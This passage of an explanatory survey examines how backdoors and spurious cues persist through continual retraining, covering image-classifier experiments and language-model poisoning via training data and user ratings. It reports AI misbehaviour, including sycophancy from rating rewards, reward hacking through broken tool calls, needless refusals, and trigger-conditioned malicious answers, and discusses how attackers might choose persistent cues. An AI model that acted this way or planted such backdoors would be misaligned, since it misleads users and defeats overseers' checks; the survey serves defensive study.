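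However, we can infer little about neural networks from the theorem, because it assumes that each loss is strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Clean training then ends at the same point wherever it starts, so the backdoor's eventual removal follows almost directly from the assumption. But a network has many sets of weights that do equally well on clean images, and some of them may keep the backdoor. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalize the backdoor. The theorem also assumes that the later data come from the original distribution, although the model is being retrained because the data have drifted.

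### What fifteen updates did to three triggers

Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-9, on half of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. They then fine-tuned it 15 times on the other half, simulating drift with the gradual rotation or colour shift described earlier. They used three triggers with false labels: a small patch (BadNets), a faint pattern blended into the whole image (Blend) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The attacker normally poisoned 10% of either the initial dataset or the dataset for the first update. All results are averages over five models.

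The success rate of every trigger fell gradually over the clean updates, while ordinary accuracy stayed level. Backdoors from the first update generally faded sooner than those from the initial training, even when the same share of the data was poisoned. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads a backdoor more widely through the network, making it harder for later fine-tuning to remove. If this holds more generally, a cue a model picks up during retraining should fade sooner than one it learned in its initial training.

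More visible triggers survived longer. Larger patches, stronger blended patterns and greater warping all lasted through more updates, and WaNet, the least visible of the three triggers, faded fastest. This makes physical cues a concern, because they can be large and obvious without looking suspicious. Li and colleagues mention real objects as a possible compromise between stealth and survival, but they didn't test any.

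The backdoor faded faster when drift was larger, because the more the new images differed from the old ones, the more the weights had to change. An operator whose environment hardly changes therefore gets less of this accidental protection.

Poisoning more of the data helped the backdoor survive only up to a point. Survival first rose with the poisoned share, as the theorem predicts, then fell, eventually reaching zero for all three triggers on both datasets. Li and colleagues' only explanation is that the loss of a real network is more complicated than the one in the theorem.

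### Removing a backdoor with the learning rate

The theorem suggested that a high learning rate early in fine-tuning should speed up forgetting, and the experiments confirmed this. Raising the constant rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but it also made the models less accurate. After 15 updates, accuracy had dropped from 99% to 91% on the digits and from 92% to 60% on the photographs.

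A schedule called slanted triangular learning rates avoided most of this damage. Within each update, the learning rate rises steadily from zero to a high peak, here 0.5, then falls steadily back to zero. The high rate moves the weights far from where they were, and the falling rate lets them settle. In most cases survivability dropped to zero after one clean update, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. Training for longer instead, by increasing each update from 5 to 20 passes through the data, took four times as much computation and shortened survival only slightly.

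The schedule takes little compute, and the operator doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. But it works by making the model forget whatever the new data don't reinforce, which can include useful knowledge. Accuracy stayed high in a test where every update covered the same ten classes. A model that also has to handle rare cases missing from the latest data could lose that ability along with the backdoor.

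A backdoor that fades slowly can become hard to detect before it becomes harmless. Li and colleagues ran two detectors, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which look for an unusually small pattern that makes a model assign every image to one class. Both flagged all three backdoors on CIFAR-10 before any clean update. After one ordinary clean update, Neural Cleanse missed all three and TABOR found only Blend. When the researchers set the detectors to look for weaker backdoors, some settings also raised false alarms on clean models.

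### Backdoors designed to persist

Forgetting is a problem for operators too, and continual learning methods try to limit it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) tests whether six of these methods also preserve a backdoor. Four restrict how later training can overwrite earlier knowledge. SI and EWC penalize changes to important weights, XdG uses different neurons for different tasks, and LwF trains the model to keep giving its earlier answers. The other two use replay, with A-GEM storing old examples and DGR generating imitations of them. Each model learned a sequence of tasks, such as telling one pair of classes apart and then another.

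Ordinary backdoors planted in the first task also weakened here. In one example, the model went back to classifying a photograph of a dog with a trigger as "dog" at the second, third or fourth task, depending on the attack. With LwF, however, the average success rates over five tasks were still between 73% and 75%, so these backdoors had not vanished.

Guo and colleagues then built two backdoors that last longer. In the first, the attacker alters the code that calculates the loss, and the operator unknowingly uses that code for every task. In the second, the attacker controls the training of a single task, and all later training is normal. Broadly, it works by tying the trigger to weights that later training tends to change little. The table gives both attacks' success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks.

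| Continual learning method | Attacker alters the loss code | Attacker controls one task |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 95% | 90% |
| EWC | 95% | 90% |
| XdG | 89% | 82% |
| LwF | 95% | 90% |
| DGR | 94% | 89% |
| A-GEM | 92% | 93% |

Guo and colleagues don't specify when in the sequence they measured these rates. The clearest figure for the end of a sequence comes from a text classifier that learned ten tasks with XdG. The attacker controlled only the first task, but the trigger, a baseball player's name, still worked 85% of the time after the tenth. The average over all ten tasks was 93.4%. When the trigger was a physical object, an orange ball in photographs, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with LwF and 82% with DGR.

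These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because Li and colleagues' attacker can only poison data, whereas Guo and colleagues' attackers interfere with the training itself. The 2025 work shows that clean updates can't be relied on to remove every backdoor, particularly when the model or training code comes from an outside source. It doesn't show that a backdoor planted by a sticker or billboard in otherwise honest data would last as long.

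A training method that preserves what the model learned from an earlier dataset may still protect such a cue if the cue was important for fitting that dataset, because the method does not distinguish spurious features from core ones. This is an inference, and the ordinary backdoors did weaken, which suggests that the protection is only partial.

### When the poisoning does not stop

Survivability measures how long a backdoor lasts after the poisoning ends. That makes sense for an attacker who tampers with one dataset, but a cue in the environment may be present every time the operator collects data, in which case the model learns it again at each update.

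A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each update keeps a share $\rho$ of the weight the model already gives to the cue and, if the new data contain the cue, adds an amount $a$:

$$w_{k+1} = \rho\,w_k + a$$

If the cue appears in only one dataset, its weight after $k$ clean updates is $\rho^k a$, which shrinks towards zero. If it appears in every dataset, its weight approaches $a/(1-\rho)$, which is at least $a$. The table uses invented values of $\rho$ and sets $a$ to 1.

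| Share of the weight kept at each update | One poisoned dataset, after three clean updates | Cue present at every update, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.1 |

The large values in the last column are probably too high for a real network, because once a cue predicts the label, few errors remain to strengthen it further. A cue that changes from one dataset to the next wouldn't build up this way. But even a model that forgets 90% of the cue's earlier weight at each update keeps the full weight added by the latest one. A learning-rate schedule that erases old cues can't erase one in the current training data, and a high learning rate may help the model learn that cue faster.

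Li and colleagues' tests of continued poisoning are consistent with this. When the attacker poisoned a large enough share of every update, the backdoor remained intact. In other tests, the attacker poisoned two or five updates and then stopped. The backdoor usually survived longer after more poisoned updates, but the pattern varied with the trigger and the dataset. The triangular schedule still reduced survivability to zero after repeated poisoning, but only once the poisoning had stopped.

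All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers with artificial drift. Other systems, including language models that continue to be trained, may forget at different rates. Li and colleagues also used false labels and triggers unrelated to the drift, unlike a billboard that helps the model adapt to a new town. No experiment described here tracked a cue like the billboard through a series of updates.

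In the billboard attack, the cue stays in place until the attacker swaps the pictures, so the operator may never collect a clean dataset before the attack begins. After the swap, the pictures contradict the lamps, so any new images the operator collects and labels correctly will weaken the correlation, and the next update can start to correct the model. The model stays exposed roughly until that update, which could take anywhere from a day to several months, depending on the operator. An attacker could avoid this correction by swapping the pictures only briefly. If the operator collects images at even intervals over 30 days, a ten-minute swap would affect about 0.02% of them, probably too few to change much of what the model learns.

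## When each update brings a different cue

If the same billboard appears in every update's data, nothing in training discourages the model from relying on it. Changing the cue from one town to the next often doesn't help a model that trains on one town at a time, because each cue has no exceptions in its own town's data. Training on both towns' data at once can help, because each town's cue is useless in the other and only the core feature works in both.

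*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biologist whose classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The biologist retrains it on new photographs with varied backgrounds, but the colleague who supplied the husky pictures had put a watermark on every one, so the classifier can now learn to recognise huskies by the watermark instead of the snow.

### One true rule and three cues

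To study this problem, Busch and colleagues built ConCon, a set of computer-generated images that each show four objects of varying shape, size, material and colour. The true rule, which never changes, is that an image is positive if it contains both a sphere and a small cube. The model learns three tasks in order, each with 6,000 training images and its own cue. In the first task, every positive image also contains a blue object and no negative image does. The cue is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

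A model can therefore solve every task perfectly with either the true rule or the cue. In the first task, each training image has both the sphere-and-cube pair and a blue object, for which the answer is "yes", or neither, for which the answer is "no". No training image has only one of the two, so the model's answer for such an image doesn't affect its training error.

Whether the three tasks together rule out the cues depends on where else each cue appears. In the "strict" design, a cue from one task can turn up at random in the others. A negative image in the metal task may contain a blue object, for example, so "blue means yes" fails there. Let $g$ mean that the image contains the pair, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ that it contains each of the three cues, and $r$ that the model answers "yes". With $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", a model that fits all three tasks must satisfy

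$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3)$$

So it must answer "yes" when the pair appears with at least one cue, and without the pair it may answer "yes" only when all three cues appear together. The simplest rule that meets both conditions is the true rule, $g$. Busch and colleagues argue that any other rule that fits must contain $g$ and is therefore more complicated. An example is "the pair, or all three cues at once". A network that prefers simple solutions should therefore find $g$ if it trains on all the tasks jointly.

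In the "disjoint" design, every positive image contains its own task's cue and no other, and negative images contain no cues. At every stage, a model can fit all the training images by labeling an image positive if it contains any cue seen so far, without using the spheres and cubes. Joint training doesn't help, because no image contradicts this rule. Busch and colleagues note that real cues often behave this way, such as a watermark that only one data source uses.

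### Accuracy when the cues carry no information

Busch and colleagues tested models on neutral images to find out which rule they had learned. In these images, blue, metal and large objects appear at random, and only the true rule determines the label. Half of the images are positive, so guessing scores 50%. A ResNet-18 trained directly on neutral images reached 97.0%, so it can learn the rule. The table gives its accuracy on neutral images, averaged over five runs, when it was trained on the three tasks instead.

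| Training on the three tasks | Disjoint design | Strict design |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, no protection against forgetting | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| One after another, with EWC | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| One after another, with replay of 100 old images | 50.1% | 51.0% |
| One after another, with all old images kept | 49.9% | 72.6% |
| All together from the start | 50.0% | 95.7% |

In the disjoint design, every method did about as well as guessing. Yet the model with replay had forgotten almost nothing. After the third task, it still correctly classified 100% of the test images from the first task and 99.6% of those from the second, as long as the cues matched the labels. Replay had preserved the cue-based rule behind those answers. An operator who tests an updated model on old local data could therefore see that it has forgotten little and wrongly conclude that it has learned the right rule.

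A model that answers "yes" to any cue seen so far should score 50% on neutral images. If the material of each of the four objects is random, only $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, of images have no metal object. The model therefore says "yes" to nearly every neutral image and gets the positive half right. Busch and colleagues found this pattern after the second and third tasks.

In the strict design, the small replay memory didn't even prevent forgetting. Accuracy on the first two tasks fell to 54.6% and 59.6%, probably because the cues now conflict and the model can't just add a new one to those it already uses. The memory also held only 100 images, less than 1% of the 12,000 training images from those tasks.

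The gap between 72.6% and 95.7% is the most surprising result, because by the third task both models had access to the same images. The gap is much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 5.8 and 2.0 percentage points.

Some of the sequentially trained model's lower accuracy comes from ordinary overfitting. It classified 99.7% of its training images correctly but only about 89% of new images from the same three tasks, compared with about 99% for the jointly trained model. On neutral images, the sequential model's accuracy fell another 16 points and the joint model's only three, which suggests that the sequential model also relied more on the cues. It may have kept its detector for blue objects and memorised the later images that contradicted it, but the experiment didn't test this.

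The gap also appeared in only one of the two kinds of model. The other kind first identifies the properties of each object and then classifies the image from that description. In the strict design, it scored 70.8% after joint training and 69.9% after training in sequence with all old images kept. It was weaker in general, scoring 80.3% even when trained directly on neutral images. Only one network therefore provides evidence that the order of training does harm even when the operator keeps all the data.

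In this experiment, fine-tuning the existing model left it more dependent on the cues than retraining from scratch did. If this result holds more widely, an operator who has kept all the old data has a reason to retrain from scratch.

### How much old data a model needs to see again

*Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022) studied changing cues before ConCon. It divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes, one with vehicles and horses and the other with the remaining animals. The colour of a small square added to training images corresponded to the class, and the two colours changed with each of ten tasks. The test images had no squares. When every training image had a square, the methods tested averaged less than 70% accuracy, while a model trained without squares reached 96.73%. When at most three-quarters of the training images had a square, replay and plain fine-tuning did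 better than the specialised methods tested.

Lesort also introduced the term "local spurious features" for cues that predict the label within one task but not across the whole sequence. If all the cars in this month's data are red and all the bikes are white, colour is a local spurious feature, even if next month's data include white cars. Lesort called replay an excellent solution because it lets the model compare data from different tasks, but the ConCon results show that replay needs enough old images and can't help when the combined data don't contradict the cues.

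Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, tested whether dividing the data does harm even when nobody adds a cue. They split image collections randomly into four parts and trained a network on one part after another. To rule out forgetting as a cause, they saved a copy of the network after each part and fed the features from all the copies to a final linear classifier. This ensemble kept everything the network had learned at each stage, but it still did worse than a network that trained at each stage on all the data so far.

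Their explanation is that a network trained on one part learns features that work there and may never learn those that would help across all the parts. Saving its weights can't recover a feature it never learned. The same reasoning applies to ConCon, where a model that solved the first task by detecting blue objects may have learned nothing useful about spheres and cubes.

Hess and colleagues also measured how much replay the network needs to match the ensemble. With about 3% of the earlier images stored, the network often did worse than the ensemble, and with 15% it did as well. Storing 30% closed about half of the gap between the ensemble and the network that had all the data. LwF and a related method that preserves the old model's features matched the ensemble but did worse than the network that had all the data.

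These percentages will vary with the dataset, and Hess and colleagues measured general accuracy, not reliance on a cue. Still, their results suggest that a memory large enough to keep a model from forgetting may be too small to correct a wrong rule it has learned.

### Bias that passes forward and backward

ConCon has a cue in every task. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, instead put a cue in one task and looked for its effects in another that had none. They used three datasets:

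- Split CIFAR-100S divides small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. In a task with the strongest bias, 99% of the images in half of the classes are greyscale and 99% of those in the other half are in colour.
- CelebA contains photographs of faces. The model has to decide whether a person is young, and gender is the cue.
- Split ImageNet-100 has a natural cue, a watermark that appears on many pictures of cartons.

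To measure reliance on a cue, the experimenters take the images that the model classifies correctly, change only the cue, and count how many answers become wrong. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and switching those 800 between colour and greyscale makes it misclassify 200, its cue-flip rate is 25%. This rate roughly measures how many correct answers an attacker who controls the cue could spoil. Changing only the gender of a face is difficult, so for CelebA, Lee and colleagues instead compared the model's accuracy on men and women of the same class.

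Lee and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, a frozen model and six continual learning methods. Most of these methods have a setting that trades stability (keeping what the model already knows) against plasticity (learning new things easily). The team varied this setting and compared models with a similar balance, so that the main difference was the bias in the other task.

In the forward tests, only the first task was biased. The methods carried its bias into the second task, more strongly when set to favour stability. In the backward tests, only the second task was biased. Learning that task made the model rely on the cue in the first task too, and this effect grew with plasticity. Plain fine-tuning spread the most bias backward, and a frozen model spread the least.

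| Dataset | Old bias affects the new task | New bias affects the old task |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Yes, even with plain fine-tuning | Yes |
| CelebA | With continual learning methods, but not with plain fine-tuning | Yes |
| Split ImageNet-100 | Yes, even with plain fine-tuning | No clear effect |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the exception on ImageNet-100 arises because the model tended to assign old images to the classes it had learned last, whether or not the second task contained a bias.

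An operator therefore can't avoid the problem by favoring either stability or plasticity. Methods that protect old knowledge also protect old cues. If the model instead adapts freely, a new cue can spread to situations it used to handle well. For example, if a car drives in two towns, a cue planted in the second could also work in the first, where the attacker has never been.

Longer sequences gave similar results. After a biased first task and nine unbiased ones, models still relied more on colour in the tenth task than models whose first task was unbiased, especially with methods set to favour stability. The backdoors in Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, usually faded over a series of clean updates. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and every update covered the same classes.

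Biases also accumulated. In a sequence of five tasks, the model relied more on colour in the last, unbiased task when more of the earlier tasks had the colour bias. This also happened with different cues. When gender predicted the label in the first CelebA task and smiling predicted it in the second, the model showed both biases in the third, where neither cue was useful. Of these tests, this one is closest to a model picking up a new local cue at each site and keeping the old ones.

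Without a comparison model, the cue-flip rate can mislead. On ten CIFAR tasks with varying levels of bias, plain fine-tuning had a rate of 52.0% and LwF a rate of 28.0%. Fine-tuning might therefore seem to have learned the cue more strongly, but it had forgotten so much that its average accuracy was only 19.5%, compared with 59.6% for LwF. A model that barely recognises an image may change its answer after almost any alteration. (Lee and colleagues also reduced the rate by retraining the last layer on a balanced set of stored images.)

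### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that a model can retain what it has learned and still use the wrong information. They study confounders, properties such as a patient's age that affect both the image and the diagnosis. In one test, a model learned from five sets of synthetic images in which both the confounder and the relevant signal changed from set to set. Models trained with two continual learning methods, ACIL and F-OAL, forgot almost nothing, but their accuracy differed by an average of 28 to 29 percentage points from what a model using only the relevant signal could achieve. Their accuracy can be higher or lower than that benchmark, because a confounder raises accuracy while it matches the labels.

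Shah and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a more recent kind of image network, on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. The patients were younger in the early stages of training and older in the later ones. The researchers measured how strongly the network's internal features depended on age, on a scale where 0 means no dependence. The average was 0.086 for ordinary training, 0.094 with EWC and 0.051 with LwF. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.05, so these figures don't show that protection against forgetting made the networks rely more on age. They don't refute Lee and colleagues' result either, because the age distribution changed at every stage and the experiment had no version with an unbiased task for comparison.

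For a smaller test in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on eight groups of classes from CIFAR-100, then on four new groups, two of which had a magenta patch in the corner of every image. A model trained from scratch on the new groups was slightly more accurate when the patch was visible (62.8%) than when a black square covered it (60.8%). Unexpectedly, the models with earlier training were less accurate when the patch was visible. With one replay method, accuracy was 60.1% with the patch and 67.6% without it.

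This test is only weak evidence that earlier training protects a model against a new cue. The same patch marked two groups, so it couldn't help the model tell them apart and was a much weaker cue than the billboards. The text is also inconsistent about whether the models with earlier training ended up more or less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

The largest network Hess and colleagues tested was ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer. They leave open whether models with billions of parameters have more or less need to see their data together. They expect the effect to be small when an operator cautiously fine-tunes a pretrained model, since its features hardly change, and larger when continued training is extensive enough to reshape them. Lesort had found that using a pretrained network could remove the harm from the coloured squares, which were meaningless noise to it.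 But pretraining did not prevent the classifier from relying on local spurious features among the meaningful ones, and a pretrained network would probably recognise a billboard as meaningful.

### If an attacker chose the cues

None of these studies includes an attacker. The experimenters added the cues or found them in existing datasets, and they measured lost accuracy or changed answers, not whether someone could make the model produce a chosen output. Most of the tasks are small, and several use synthetic images or artificial changes to photographs. The results show how a model can come to rely on more cues over a series of updates, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

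The ConCon logic suggests that an attacker would prefer pictures made for the attack to common objects such as stickers or parked vans. A common object could easily appear later without the matching label, which would give the model evidence against the old cue, as in the strict design. The attacker could avoid this by using a different set of pictures in each town and never showing a set anywhere else. The rule "follow whichever billboard is present" would then fit all the data from every town, as in the disjoint design, and keeping more old images or retraining from scratch would not expose it.

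In the disjoint design, however, every positive image has a cue. If an attacker put billboards by only some of the traffic lights in each town, the images without billboards wouldn't contradict the cue, but the model would still have to use the lamp to classify them. This probably happened in the traffic-light experiment when only some lights had billboards. Nobody appears to have tested partial coverage over several towns.

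## Language models that go on being trained

A language model writes text instead of choosing between fixed classes, so training can tie a cue to a behavior such as refusing a request, writing code or giving harmful advice. Developers usually keep training a model after its release, and customers may train their own copies. Much of the new data comes from prompts, conversations and ratings, which outsiders can supply.

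### How language models change after release

Customers can download a model and fine-tune it on their own examples, or upload the examples to a provider that trains a private copy. Poisoned examples then affect only that copy. Several experiments described below used OpenAI's fine-tuning service on models up to GPT-4.1.

Developers also retrain the main model that everyone uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this retraining for ChatGPT. The first is fine-tuning on ideal answers from people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

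An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this signal probably contributed to the model flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. The case involved a spurious cue, because users sometimes rate an answer highly for agreeing with them, but it wasn't an attack or a backdoor.

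Updates can be much more frequent. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its Tab feature on whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect data for the next training step. It describes releasing a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, Composer learned in production to make broken tool calls because these avoided negative rewards.

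Stored memory and retrieved documents can change a chatbot's answers without changing its weights. The chatbot adds saved notes about a user, or text from a document search, to its prompt, so deleting that text removes its effect on later answers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses the term "live data poisoning" for attacks on both user feedback and retrieved content, but only attacks on feedback involve retraining. Planted text can still reach the weights if a developer later trains on conversations that contain it.

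### Cues in text

In text, a cue can be a word, a format, a date in the prompt or a sign of which group the user belongs to. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the experimenters created a cue purely by choosing which restaurant reviews to keep. They kept only the positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive opinion when the word "ambiance" appeared.

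The same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a shop fine-tunes an assistant on old conversations that include their dates, and most of the refunds were given in December. The assistant might learn to offer refunds in December, whatever the customer's complaint.

An attacker can also plant a trigger phrase in the training data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used the name James Bond. In the clean-label version of the attack, where the poisoned examples are correctly labeled, the name appeared in positive texts such as a friendly greeting. The trigger's effect could also carry over to other tasks. In examples from the paper, poisoned models classified an obscene message containing the name as not obscene and a violent one containing it as no threat.

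### Unintended cues in released models

Developers assemble training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Each dataset also has its own style, which can become a cue for that behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in released models. When asked whether 5+8=13, for instance, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

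The training data for commercial models are secret, so Murray and colleagues traced the causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published their data:

| Cue in the prompt | Where it appeared in training | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset | Wrote code that nobody had asked for |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | 23% of prompts in one maths dataset, 0.07% in the other maths datasets | Tried to use a software tool it didn't have 50% more often, and made more mistakes |
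| The layout of data-extraction tasks | Tasks that ask for answers such as "yes" or "no" | Gave answers 70% shorter and did 14% worse on logic questions |
| "When did this person invent that?" | About 250 examples that correct a false claim | Rejected true claims as well |

The evidence is strongest for the last row, because Murray and colleagues retrained the model on different data. The model rejected fewer true claims when they removed some of the 250 examples or added examples of true claims being accepted. This fits the earlier theory about exceptions to a cue. In the other rows, the behaviour matches the data, but there was no test of what happens when the data change.

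Murray and colleagues tested commercial models with an automated search that repeatedly rewrites prompts toward whatever caused a failure. It found needless refusals in every model they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The rates reached 100%, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because the search selected prompts that cause failures. When the researchers reworded the prompts and asked again, most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of answers.

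Murray and colleagues found no attacker behind any of these cues. Someone who discovers one can still use it, though they would gain little by adding LaTeX to a maths question to get a worse answer. A cue that switched off refusals would be much more useful to an attacker.

### Narrow fine-tuning and inductive backdoors

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour can make a language model behave badly in other ways. In earlier work led by Jan Betley, models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing harmless examples into the training data can seem to solve this problem when the bad behaviour remains and appears only in response to a cue.

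In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of these were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a malicious answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 0% for one bored on a road trip.

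Mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations made the effect larger. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 31.2%. The ordinary conversations taught the models to behave well without the coding format, but included nothing to discourage bad behaviour when a prompt used it.

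In an inductive backdoor, the model arrives at both the trigger and the resulting behaviour by generalizing, so neither has to appear in the training data. The fish experiment comes close to this, since its training data contained only recipes, with no questions about maritime business and no malicious advice about it. An inspector who searched the data for that trigger and behaviour would find neither, although the poisonous recipes would reveal the attack.

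Betley's group has also built a dataset in which each example looks harmless on its own. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it contains 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers match details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. Those 90 questions all ask for the same unusual answer format. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 normally behaves well, but when a prompt asks for that format, it can adopt Hitler's identity and give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The trigger is in the training data, so only the behaviour is inductive. A filter that checks each example for harmful content would probably let all 90 through.

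One remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to learn it as a default. For the Hitler dataset, the instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without any instruction, most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even in the special format, whereas models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. With the training instruction, the rate for inoculated models was close to 100%. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, because the wording of the instruction had become a cue regardless of its meaning.

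All these results come from laboratory experiments, with datasets designed to produce or suppress bad behaviour. But according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has already used the remedy, inoculation prompting, in training its production models. In their tests closer to that kind of training, in which the model learns from its own answers, the rates of malicious answers were lower but not always zero.

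### How many poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share, which suggested that larger datasets would be safer.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received more data, as is usual. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, then tested whether the phrase made the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

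The worked example for classifiers suggests why: clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the connection between the trigger and the target behavior. The model still needs enough updates to learn that connection, and how many it gets depends on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found some support for this. When they put many poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the model was then updated on poisoned data fewer times.

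Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to retraining after release. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests, but included examples in which it complied with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Both models behaved normally when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

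A large dataset also makes poisoning harder to notice. Suppose it contains $n$ poisoned examples out of $N$, and a reviewer reads $m$ at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, someone who reads 200 examples has a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the poisoned examples. If 250 of a million are poisoned, the chance is 5%.

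The figure of 250 comes from a simple behaviour that the attacker spelled out in full, and it is not a universal threshold. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also cite the James Bond work, which they say needed only 100 poisoned examples during fine-tuning. Unintended cues can need few examples too. In Tülu 3, the roughly 250 corrections of false claims about inventions were about 0.03% of the 940,000 training examples, although other examples that taught the model to contradict users strengthened the effect.

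### Poisoning through user ratings

The attackers in those experiments write entire training examples, but a chatbot's users can normally only write prompts and rate the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a user could still change what the model says to everyone.

A rating can only reinforce an answer the model gives. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one. When the developer later trains the model on the ratings, the false statement becomes more likely, even in answers to users who never asked for a random choice.

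Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, using 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. They tried to plant knowledge of a made-up animal, false financial news, and a tendency to write code that skips a security check on internet connections.

| Planted content | Poisoned choice in a two-option test | Poisoned open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
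| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed. The number of malicious ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

The last column is more relevant to a chatbot, whose users rarely offer it two answers to choose from. In open answers about the animal and the news, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. In a preliminary test, only 16% of open answers were poisoned even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often. With DPO, a different training method, the effects were about 11% in the two-option test and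 5% in open answers. These effects are much smaller than the main results, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

None of these attacks installed a trigger. Any user could bring out the false belief or bad habit, so the developer could find it by asking the right question. Earlier studies had planted triggers through poisoned ratings, but Hillel and colleagues note that such work typically assumed the attacker also wrote the answers. An attacker who can only prompt the model and rate its answers would have to make the ratings depend on a phrase or format, and *LLM Hypnosis* doesn't test this.

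Many developers also use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the language model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) showed that poisoned preferences can pass through the reward model to the language model. The higher the reward model scored the poisoned answers, the more often the language model expressed the attacker's chosen opinion about a target, such as a company or person. Positive opinions were generally easier to plant than negative ones.

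*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that attackers could use thumbs-up ratings to shift a commercial model gradually, without access to the developer's systems. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has done this. The simulations used models with about 7 billion parameters and didn't filter out suspicious accounts. The GPT-4o episode shows that ratings can help change a major product in ways its developer's tests miss, though the cause in that case was ordinary users' preferences, not an attack.

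### What later fine-tuning removes

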